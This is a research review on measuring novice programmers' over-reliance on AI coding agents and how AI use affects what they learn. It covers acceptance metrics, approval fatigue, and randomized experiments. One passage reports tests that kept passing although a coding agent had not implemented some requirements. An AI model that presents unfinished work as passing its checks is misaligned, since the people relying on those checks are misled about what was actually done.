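Questions about over-reliance often measure something else. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 software professionals how often they had prioritised AI over documentation or discussions with colleagues. Someone who often does this may still check every answer, and respondents did describe verifying the output. Another question is closer to the process definition: "Would you be comfortable using LLM-generated code in production systems without human review?" But it asks about comfort, not about what the person has done. The researchers say they designed the questionnaire to explore people's experiences and didn't statistically validate it.

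A 2025 study by Pitts and colleagues provides a more direct test. It found a correlation of 0.36 between self-rated and measured over-reliance. Students rated how far they had accepted suggestions without understanding them, questioned them, used them immediately out of habit, or checked them against their own knowledge. With only 50 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58. Even at 0.36, the ratings would account for only about 13% of the variation in measured over-reliance. The conditions also favoured a match, because students were describing a task they had just finished.

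Questionnaires can't measure over-reliance well under the outcome definition. A student who accepts the wrong suggestion `count--;` because she believes it is right can't report that it was wrong. She may be able to say whether she read the line or ran the program, so self-reports suit the process definition better.

### When to use a questionnaire

Researchers need to ask students about anything that logs don't record, such as their previous experience with AI, their reasons for using it and how confident they feel about checking a coding agent's work. One student told Hak and colleagues that not using AI could feel like a disadvantage when everyone else was handing in assignments on time, a pressure that a recording of the student using AI would not show.

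Trust is also worth measuring for its own sake, for example to see whether a lesson on AI's mistakes makes students more sceptical. The researcher would need separate evidence that the students also check more code.

Students' answers about their behaviour are likely to be more useful if researchers ask about particular events soon after they happen. "Did you run the program before you kept this line?" is easier to answer accurately than "Do you usually verify AI output?" The researcher can also show the student the line and compare her answer with the log.

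Comparing what students report with what they do requires a way to link the two records. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, surveyed data science students in four waves over a ten-week term. Average self-reported over-reliance stayed a little above the midpoint of the scale, but the surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether individual students had changed. If each student entered the same random code in every survey and in the programming tool, researchers could link that student's records without putting names on the answers.

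## Measuring acceptance when a coding agent writes the program

A coding agent may ask a student to approve every step, or it may never ask. If she dislikes the result, she may type another instruction instead of undoing anything. Researchers have to decide which of these events count as acceptance, and their choice can greatly change her acceptance rate.

### One request, six acceptance rates

Suppose the student has finished her counting program and tells an agent to make it read the numbers from a file and to add tests. The agent writes 120 lines across five files, editing the main program and the counter and creating a file loader, some tests and a README (a page of instructions). It asks seven times for permission to edit a file or run a command, and she agrees each time.

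She then runs the program and notices that it counts zero as negative. She types "zero isn't negative", and the agent corrects one line in the counter and one in the tests, which had expected the same wrong answer. She deletes the 20-line README and commits the rest. A researcher could score the agent's first attempt in at least six ways:

| Unit | What counts as accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|
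| Approval | Permission requests she granted | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Commit | Requests that ended in a commit | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Changed line | Lines she committed as first written | 98 of 120 (82%) |
| Changed file | Files she kept in some form | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Block of changed lines | Blocks she committed as first written | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Finished feature | Features she kept as first delivered | 0 of 1 (0%) |

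The finished feature is probably closest to what the beginner was judging, since she tried the program rather than reading the code. But an hour's session may produce only two or three features, too few for a reliable acceptance rate. There are more blocks, but they vary in size. If a new test file is a single block, correcting one line counts as rejecting the whole file.

### What an approval shows

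Approvals are easy to log, but some tools no longer require them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to request permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on most individual and team plans began running in auto mode on 14 August 2026. A log from such a session may contain no student approvals.

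The acceptance rate also depends on what users are asked to approve. The website Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's data, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines what it intends to do. Hyrax infers that developers read plans and approve the other requests without reading them, but the difference could also arise if most commands are harmless and users sometimes reject sensible plans because they want something else.

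Hyrax also describes a test that provides better evidence of inattention. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that new Claude Code users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy, so automatic approval isn't a sign of inexperience.

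### Other candidate measures

Researchers could instead measure how a student checks the agent's work, or what she can do with it afterwards:

| Measure | What it misses | Use with students so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changes she opens before approving or committing them | Whether she read them | Survey answers and code reading labelled on video, but no log of each change |
| Viewing time per changed line | Which lines she looked at, and whether they mattered | Proposal only |
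| Tests she runs or writes | Whether the tests check anything useful | Counts from recordings |
| Changes she reverts | Corrections she requests in a new prompt | Counts from recordings |
| Whether she can explain or modify the result | Whether she checked it before accepting it | Modification tasks with older tools, and self-ratings with agents |

Viewing time is hard to interpret. If the student keeps the 120-line change open for a minute, she averages half a second per line, but she may have skimmed everything or sensibly spent the whole minute on the line that decides which numbers to count. A researcher could give more weight to such critical lines, as Sahoo and colleagues did with module names in Ansible.

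The first two measures also work only if the tool shows code. The study platform in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) deliberately hides the code, so participants can check only how the program behaves. The researchers therefore recorded which features participants tried in sample applications.

Developers' logs suggest that a count of reverted changes would miss many rejections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns and pushed back in a later message, for example with a correction or a report of a failure, in about 46%. The researchers also define two survival measures:

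```
coding efficiency  = agent lines committed / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines committed
                     / (all lines the agent wrote - lines it later overwrote)
```

Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Agents typically overwrite their own code because the user asked for a change, so the survival rate leaves out the kind of rejection the student made when she typed "zero isn't negative".

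A larger share of code survived in sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of what the developer committed (69.9%) than in sessions where both contributed (62.6%). Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's output may have been better in the sessions where it wrote nearly everything, or that users may have examined it less.

For scoring explanations, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers separate guides for how well people understand the process and the solution. The researchers tried the guides on ten experienced developers, so using them with beginners is still a proposal.

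### Beginners building with agents

*Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recordings of beginners. "Vibe coding" is the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's term for building software by telling an AI what to do without reading the code it writes. Nine CS1 students and ten students from an advanced software engineering course each had an hour to build a budgeting web application.

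They used Replit, a browser-based tool that doesn't show code by default. It has two assistants, one that edits files directly and one whose edits the user must approve. Even within one session, then, only some changes produce an acceptance event. The researchers labelled students' actions from the screen recordings:

| Action | Count |
|---|---|
| Tried the application with ordinary input | 1,067 |
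| Tried it with unusual input, such as a negative number | 26 |
| Wrote a prompt to fix a fault | 230 |
| Wrote another kind of prompt | 147 |
| Accepted a proposed change | 105 |
| Returned to an earlier version | 7 |
| Read code or logs | 122 |
| Edited code or logs | 13 |

The 19 students wrote 230 prompts to fix faults, and four of them abandoned their project midway and started again. Looking only at accepted and reverted changes would miss this and make the students seem satisfied with nearly everything.

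Only four of the nine CS1 students read any code, compared with nine of the ten advanced students. (The paper gives the average share of actions involving code or logs as 0.09% for CS1 students and 0.35% for advanced students, but those figures can't be right because such actions made up 7.4% of the total.) About 29% of the CS1 students' prompts were vague, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% of the advanced students' prompts.

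Whether the CS1 students over-relied under the process definition depends on what counts as a check. Most of them never read the code, but students in both groups constantly tried out the application, though nobody wrote automated tests. Geng and colleagues suggest that students rarely tried unusual input because many of their applications were still failing on ordinary input.

Reviewing an agent's code may also be the hardest part of the work for beginners. In *AgentForge*, novices practised planning a repair, writing it, running tests and reviewing code with agents. Everyone completed the planning and writing exercises, but only 80.6% completed the review, which took the longest and the most exchanges with the AI. But among the 31 who tried all four exercises, the differences in completion could be due to chance.

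Some beginners lack basic computer skills. *Vibe coding before the trend* (2026) describes marketing and journalism students who installed Cursor, an AI code editor, and then couldn't find it on their computers. Researchers should check that students can find and open a changed file before treating unopened files as evidence of carelessness.

Other studies of vibe coding provide less evidence about acceptance. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 undergraduates of mixed experience at a nine-hour hackathon. In an exit survey, 22 of 27 respondents said their application had some bugs, and few said they had used AI output without rework or further prompts. The researchers collected no activity logs, so they couldn't compare these answers with what students did.

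*Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) classed 57% of 9,709 prompts from 110 students as delegation. These included any prompt in which a student pasted code or assignment text without asking a question or reporting an error. The students used a chat assistant, not an agent, and the researchers didn't record which answers they used.

### The ownership study

Students further into their degrees have used agents on a much larger scale. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs in an elective course on developing software with AI. Each pair had a week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines, for 30% of the final grade. They had to write a dated specification of each part before writing its code, save every prompt, and label each commit with the agent that produced it.

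These students were not beginners. Of the 33 out of 36 who answered a survey, 82% were in their seventh or eighth semester and 64% had worked in software development, mostly as interns. But only 21% had previously let an agent carry out tasks autonomously.

The pairs delivered 780,614 lines in total, but the median project had 11,115. Three pairs reached the target, all by including generated code that their applications never used. In one project, the application used 742 of 137,733 lines. Another contained 13,000 generated tests that didn't test the application, including one that checked whether 179 was at most 1,000. Without this filler, the total falls to about 380,000 lines. Counts of accepted lines or tests would therefore have been highest for students who padded their work.

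Commit histories can mislead too. One team padded its project even though an agent had warned a student on the team that this would be deceptive. The team also rewrote its commit history so that its specifications appeared to predate the code, which Pinto and colleagues discovered from GitHub's separate activity record. Even without tampering, the records had gaps, since only 48% of the commits attributed to agents fell within two hours of a saved session.

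The survey suggests that many students accepted code they didn't feel able to judge:

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Could write instructions that get the intended result | 61% |
| Could notice when the agent departs from them | 58% |
| Could judge whether generated code is correct | 36% |
| Could not explain any part of the code to a colleague | 58% |
| Could not modify the code without the agent | 55% |
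| Read at most a fifth of the generated code before committing it | 45% |

The 36% said they were confident, but nobody tested whether they were right, and some of the other respondents may have given a neutral answer. The 58% who said they couldn't explain "any part" probably meant that they couldn't explain every part a colleague might ask about, not that they understood nothing.

Students who said they had read more of the code also rated their knowledge of it higher (a correlation of 0.35) and felt more strongly that the code was theirs (0.43). Reading may have helped them understand the code, or students who already understood it may have been more willing to read it. Both correlations are tentative because the researchers tested many relationships with only 33 people.

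Students' estimates of how much code they had written didn't match their commits. Among the 15 whose commits stated who had produced the code, the correlation between the two was 0.02. Eleven of them had never declared any handwritten or hand-edited code, yet their median estimate was that they had written 20% of the code. Some may have been counting their ideas. One student claimed 55%, explaining that the ideas and structure came before the agent's work.

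### Surrendering and regaining judgement

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) asked students to describe how their reliance on AI developed. The 43 participants were taking a third-year software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada. They already knew how to program, but 20 had no experience of web development, which the semester-long team project required. They used several AI tools, so their accounts aren't only about agents.

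The researchers combined three surveys with focus groups from eight of the 16 teams. Some students described letting AI make decisions because they were short of time and didn't know the technology. They stopped checking its output and ended up with code they couldn't understand. When this code failed, some relied on AI even more. When asked about verification, one student described giving the same problem to a different model. Students also spoke of shame, frustration and feeling that the work wasn't theirs.

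Other students kept or regained their judgement. One team accepted AI code without caring what it did, and after their project failed badly, they spent three hours watching tutorials on the framework they were using. Others edited the agent's plan before it wrote any code, or had it work in small steps that they could test. Some said that easier deadlines and a lesson on working with AI had helped.

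The closed survey questions captured little of this. Almost everyone agreed that AI had saved time or helped the team reach its goals, though after the first phase 15 of 37 respondents disagreed that it had helped them learn architecture. Cassee and colleagues therefore call for instruments that can detect when students surrender their judgement. Researchers could use logs to check whether a student edits a plan or runs the program between steps, but whether this behaviour indicates good judgement has not been tested.

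The amount of AI-written code is unlikely to be a good substitute. One student still relied heavily on AI in the second phase but had learned to control it by keeping chats short and giving it written instructions. The study also can't show how common surrender was, because the researchers didn't count cases and the focus groups left out some teams that had conflicts or members who hadn't contributed.

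### When the agent is usually right

Stronger models make outcome-based scores less informative. Suppose one student accepts every change, while another checks each one, catches half the errors and mistakenly rejects 3% of the correct changes. Their appropriate-reliance scores depend on how often the agent is right:

| Share of changes that are right | Accepts everything | Checks each change |
|---|---|---|
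| 57% (as in the Florida study) | 57% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 98% | 98% | 96% |

With the strongest agent, the student who checks the agent's code scores lower than the one who never looks at it. Their over-reliance scores would still differ (50% for the student who checks and 100% for the other), but most students would see too few errors for those scores to be reliable.

Stronger models also affect measures of checking. The students in Geng's study wrote most of their prompts to fix faults, and a better agent would have produced fewer of them. A later study with a better agent could therefore record fewer corrections even if its students checked just as carefully. Researchers should report the model version and how often its output was right.

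A program can also seem right because nobody has checked the faulty part. One of Pinto's students described tests that kept passing although the agent hadn't implemented some requirements. In the developers' logs that Baumann and colleagues analysed, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in human-only commits. The kinds of project may explain part of that difference. A beginner who only tries the application is unlikely to notice an unimplemented requirement or a security problem.

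Even a program with no faults is weak evidence of what its author understands. Seventeen of Pinto's 18 pairs listed a public web address for their application, yet most respondents said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. Pinto and colleagues plan to follow the same students through individual oral defences to see whether those who feel the code is theirs can explain and change it.

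## Testing what students learned

Acceptance rates are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. Suppose two students ask a chat assistant for the missing line of the counting loop, and both paste in `count++;`. One moves on to the next exercise, while the other asks why the line has to go inside the `if` and reads the answer. Their acceptance rates are identical, but perhaps only the second could write the line on her own next week. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because a student who ignores the suggestion and types `count++;` herself may have known it for months, in which case she learned nothing new.

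Data on whether students accept AI suggestions can't show on its own that AI harmed anyone's learning. A researcher also has to know what a student could do before the task, what she can do afterwards without AI, and what she would have been able to do afterwards if she had completed the task without it. Nobody can observe that third outcome for a student who used AI, so researchers compare groups.

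### Turning a session into an experiment

A researcher who already records sessions needs to add four steps:

1. Test everyone before the task, to get a baseline.
2. Assign students at random to work with or without AI.
3. Take the AI away and give everyone a retention test.
4. Test everyone again days or weeks later, preferably with new questions of similar difficulty.

The effect of AI on learning is then the difference between two gains:

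```
gain         = score after the task - score before it

effect of AI = average gain with AI - average gain without AI
```

*Efficiency or Understanding?*, the experiment with 30 novices in the Philippines, covers the first three steps. Students took a 20-question test, spent up to two hours on three programming problems, and took the same test again after a 15-minute break:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
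|---|---|---|
| Test before | 9.20 | 9.40 |
| Test after | 10.87 | 12.40 |
| Gain | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Fully correct programs | 39 of 45 | 28 of 45 |

The ChatGPT group produced better programs, but their test scores rose by 1.33 fewer questions than the other group's. Both groups improved, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned something, though less than the other group. Some of each group's gain may come from seeing the same questions twice in one day.

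A later test matters because students can answer an immediate one from fresh memory. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a long-standing distinction between performance, which is what people can do during practice, and learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay. One can improve while the other gets worse. Retrieving an idea from memory or correcting one's own error makes practice feel harder but often makes the learning last longer. If an assistant removes that effort, the harm may show up only on a later test.

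### Four kinds of question

A low score on a retention test can mean several things, depending on what the test asks. For the counting loop, a researcher might ask:

| What it tests | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Recall of her own code | Write down a line from the program you submitted. |
| Understanding | What does the program print for the list −2, 0, −5, and why? |
| Debugging | This version never reports more than one negative number. Find the fault. |
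| Transfer | Write a program that counts the words longer than five letters. |

Researchers should report scores for recall, understanding and transfer separately, because a student can do well on one and badly on another. A student who pasted `count++;` may forget the line but still know how counters work, while another may remember every character she typed but not know how to count words. Recall is the weakest evidence of learning of the three, because programmers look up old code all the time. Transfer is probably closest to what a teacher wants, but a student can fail a transfer question for an unrelated reason, such as not knowing how to get the length of a word.

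Quiz questions also must not reveal the answers to other questions. In one pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) saw participants scroll back and forth through the quiz and work out answers from code in other questions, so they split the quiz over several pages.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main study tested 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them had used Python at least once a week for over a year, and 29 had been coding for seven years or more, so the results may not carry over to beginners who are still learning basic concepts such as loops.

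After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, code reading and concepts.

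The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

Both the paper and the summary describe the quiz result as "17%" lower, meaning 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the drop from 67% to 50% is about 25%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, so the two figures don't match exactly. Either way, the difference is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations, and unlikely to be due to chance.

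The groups weren't perfectly matched at the start. Six people in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question check of related knowledge, but the AI group was quicker at the warm-up. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they had to do more of it. The median participant in the group without AI hit three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Some of the errors, such as forgetting to wait for an operation to finish, involved ideas that the quiz covered. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type.

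### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
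| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The groups include 24 of the 26 AI users, and one of the other two had no recording. Weighted by group size, the first three patterns average 33%. The last three average 69%, slightly above the average for people who had no AI.

In both the first and fourth patterns, people used code that the assistant had written, and Shen and Tamkin say the two patterns looked nearly the same apart from the follow-up questions. A researcher could not distinguish them from a log of accepted code alone, yet their quiz scores were 39% and 86%. However, one group had four people and the other had two, so one unusually strong participant could account for much of that gap.

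In the recordings, nine AI users pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand (the slow accept). Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. This gives some support to Jin and colleagues' decision to treat pasting and typing alike, though typing may still help beginners, who have to learn syntax as well as ideas.

The study's design may have encouraged participants to delegate to the AI. The researchers told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone the same fee, so nobody earned more by learning Trio. However, participants knew that a quiz was coming. They took it straight after the task, so the study can't show whether the gap would have lasted a week.

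Keeping the comparison group from using AI was difficult. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without that check, the "no AI" group would have contained many AI users, and the difference between the groups would probably have looked smaller than it was.

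### Students tested again after 48 hours

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied people who were much closer to being beginners. Their participants were computer science students at the University of New South Wales who were taking or had recently finished their first programming course. Each had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, either with ChatGPT or with Google search stripped of its AI features. The analysis covers 55 students:

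| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users wrote better programs but remembered less about them. The gap in recall was 12 percentage points immediately afterward and 13 two days later, so they seem to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten it faster.

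The quiz had ten open-ended questions, some about general programming concepts and others about details of the students' submitted solutions. The first asked students to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the task, 85% of students without AI recalled it accurately, compared with 48% of ChatGPT users. Judging by the counts, this question alone accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap between the groups, and the other questions about specific solutions probably account for more. Students who didn't write a line have less reason to remember it, even if they understand it. The quiz therefore shows that ChatGPT users retained less, but not that they understood C 12 points less well.

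Students also answered the same ten questions both times. The first attempt gave them practice at remembering the material, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups. The second quiz was an online survey, and students knew it was coming. The researchers did not test programming knowledge at the start, so they relied on random assignment and questions about experience to make the groups comparable.

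The comparison is also harder to interpret because students without AI worked longer, averaging 24.1 minutes to ChatGPT users' 16.4. On the third task, they took almost twice as long. Bergh and colleagues can't tell whether students without AI remembered more because they thought harder or just because they spent longer with the programs. The researchers were right not to adjust the scores for time, since finishing sooner is one of the effects of using ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, a study could have everyone work on the same material for a fixed period.

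### Experiments that found no harm

The longest of these programming experiments lasted three weeks and found no significant harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 children and teenagers who had never used a text-based language. The researchers first introduced everyone to programming in Scratch, in which learners snap blocks together, and gave them a 25-question test. They then paired learners with similar scores and randomly gave one learner in each pair access to OpenAI's Codex. The four coding approaches described earlier came from the logs of the 33 Codex users.

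During training, the Codex group scored 80% on writing programs, and the comparison group scored 44%. After writing each program, both groups had to modify a working version of it without AI. The Codex group scored 66% on these modifications and the comparison group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

All the learners then took two tests without AI, one the day after training and one a week after that. They had to write new programs, change existing ones and answer 40 multiple-choice questions. The two groups did about equally well on the first test. The Codex group scored slightly higher on the second, but the difference wasn't significant. Among learners with high Scratch scores, those who had used Codex did significantly better on the second test. These tests come closer to measuring transfer than the quiz by Bergh and colleagues, because learners had to write programs they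 hadn't seen before.

Three factors may help explain the result. Codex users had to practise on code by hand after every task, so they could not delegate everything. The comparison group could see a correct solution if they gave up on a task after a minimum time, so they didn't have to solve everything themselves. More Codex users also finished the final topic, 23 of 33 compared with 9 of 36 in the other group. They may have learned less from each task but made up for it by covering more material.

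There could have been harm even though the difference wasn't significant. An experiment with about 35 learners in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.68 standard deviations, so Kazemitabaar and colleagues could easily have missed a smaller one. Of the 90 learners who started, 21 dropped out or missed a test, which would skew the comparison if the learners lost from one group differed from those lost from the other.

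Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI raised unaided test scores, though the task was essay writing rather than programming. Their 211 students at Middlebury College in the US each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

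The first of these results has a complication. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, for instance by consulting outside material. Leaving out rule-breakers reduces the effect to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller, less certain result is also the cleaner one. (Some papers cite 0.27 as the main result, because that was the figure Contractor and Reyes gave in the July version of their paper.)

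These findings don't necessarily contradict the programming studies. Both of Contractor and Reyes's groups worked for about the same length of time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, and then took a test on facts and concepts. Having AI draft an essay about gene editing may give students more time to learn about the topic, whereas a programming student who has AI write a loop misses practice at the skill they are supposed to learn. A test of essay writing might have been a fairer comparison with the programming studies. Students wrote a second essay without AI a week later, and those who had used AI scored somewhat higher on that too, but this result could also be due to chance.

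Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. But many experiments in this field test tutors designed to hold back answers, so that average may not apply to students using an ordinary chatbot on their own.

### Why delegators and questioners aren't comparable

All of these experiments randomly assigned students to work with or without AI, but students who had AI chose how to use it. Comparing students with and without AI is therefore fair, but comparing those who delegated work to it with those who asked it questions may not be.

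A made-up class shows how misleading the second comparison can be. Suppose ten strong students would score 80% on a test and ten weak ones 40%, however they used the assistant. Eight of the strong students and two of the weak ones ask it questions, and the rest have it write their code:

```
questioners = (8 × 80 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 72%

delegators  = (2 × 80 + 8 × 40) / 10 = 48%
```

The students who asked questions average 24 points higher, even though asking had no effect on anyone's score. The opposite bias is also possible. If struggling students asked the most questions, the averages could hide a real benefit from asking.

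Shen and Tamkin's six patterns have this problem, and Anthropic notes in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish that the patterns caused the scores. Participants who repeatedly asked AI to fix their code scored 24%, but people who are already struggling have more to fix. The same caution applies to the Delft students, who tended to get lower exam grades if they asked for solutions, and to the test scores of young Codex users who took different approaches. In a follow-up analysis of the Codex users' logs, Kazemitabaar et al. (2023) wrote that they still didn't know how the learning outcomes arose.

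Contractor and Reyes also split students by how they used AI. Those who had it do the work submitted far better essays than the no-AI group, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it to explain things kept a modest lead on the test. The pattern makes sense, but only 9% of AI users, about six students, used it purely to do the work for them. Measuring how this affected them would also require comparing them with students in the no-AI group who would have done the same if they could, and nobody knows who those students are.

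With a baseline test, researchers can compare students who started with the same score but used the AI differently, some delegating work to it and others asking it questions. These students may still differ in how much they want to learn or how tired they are that day, so a difference in what they learned may not be due to how they used the AI.

For the same reason, researchers shouldn't drop people from the AI group because they didn't use the AI. Bergh and colleagues excluded one such student, who can't have changed the results much. About 30% of Contractor and Reyes's AI group didn't use it, so excluding them could have mattered a great deal. They kept everyone in, and then estimated the effect on those who used AI because they were allowed to:

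```
effect of using AI = effect of being allowed to use it
                     / increase in the share who used it

                   = 7.2 / 0.69 = 10.4 percentage points
```

This assumes that permission made no difference to students who never opened the chatbot.

### Assigning the pattern of use

To find out whether delegation itself reduces learning, researchers have to randomly assign students to delegate or not. Bergh and colleagues call for such experiments. In their own study, students chose how to use ChatGPT. Fifteen pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution, and fourteen wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

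Fan proposes keeping the AI model the same and randomly varying the kind of help it gives. Each group's assistant might respond differently to the student who wrote `count = 1;` where she needed `count++;`:

| Group | Help she gets |
|---|---|
| Answers | The corrected line, `count++;` |
| Hints | A question about what should happen to `count` at each negative number |
| Feedback on her attempt | An explanation that her line sets the counter to 1 every time |
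| Evaluation of her attempt | A verdict that the program fails on a list with two negative numbers |

A fifth group without AI would show whether any of these is better than no AI. Everyone would take the same baseline test, work for the same length of time, and take unaided tests immediately afterward and a few weeks later. The unaided tests should include debugging, new problems, and questions about the original program.

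Assigning the kind of help doesn't fully determine what students do. A student in the hints group may keep asking until the hints amount to an answer, and one in the answers group may study every line. Fan separates the condition that researchers assign from the mental work that the student does. Researchers should label that work from chat logs or recordings to check that the groups behaved differently. But they should compare test scores by assigned group, because re-sorting students by behaviour brings back the problem that random assignment was meant to remove.

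Some researchers have run trials like this outside programming. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students then scored 17% lower than the comparison group on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly assigned learners to groups and steered each group towards a different use of the same AI. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led learners to paste questions into the chatbot less but didn't raise their exam scores.

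Withholding answers can also backfire. One student in the study by Bergh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task. Fan cites another trial in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them. The best kind of help may therefore depend on how much a student already knows, which is a reason to include stronger and weaker students in every group and report their results separately.

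Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of the programming studies so far. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

```
students per group = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²
```

Researchers need about 30 people per group to detect a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is more realistic for two versions of the same assistant, they need 400 per group, or 2,000 students for all five groups. A large course taught at several universities could provide that many. In a smaller course, researchers could rotate the conditions, so that each student gets answers in the lesson on counters and hints in the lesson on files, or the reverse. They could then compare each student's results under the two conditions, although habits from one lesson might carry over into the next.

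A trial of this kind would also let researchers check the acceptance measures. Fan argues that existing data leave a "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use cover millions of conversations, mostly between chatbots and people applying skills they already have (the "stock"), and don't show whether anyone is forming new ones. Experiments do test unaided skill, but usually on a few dozen to about a thousand people. Researchers lack a large dataset linking each student's use of an ordinary assistant to her later performance without it.

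Fan tried to build such a link from the existing chat logs and course grades of 181 university students. Students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so she couldn't attribute the gap to AI. Final grades are therefore a poor substitute for a purpose-built test. A researcher who logs how students accept code in a lesson on counters also needs to give them an unaided test on counters.
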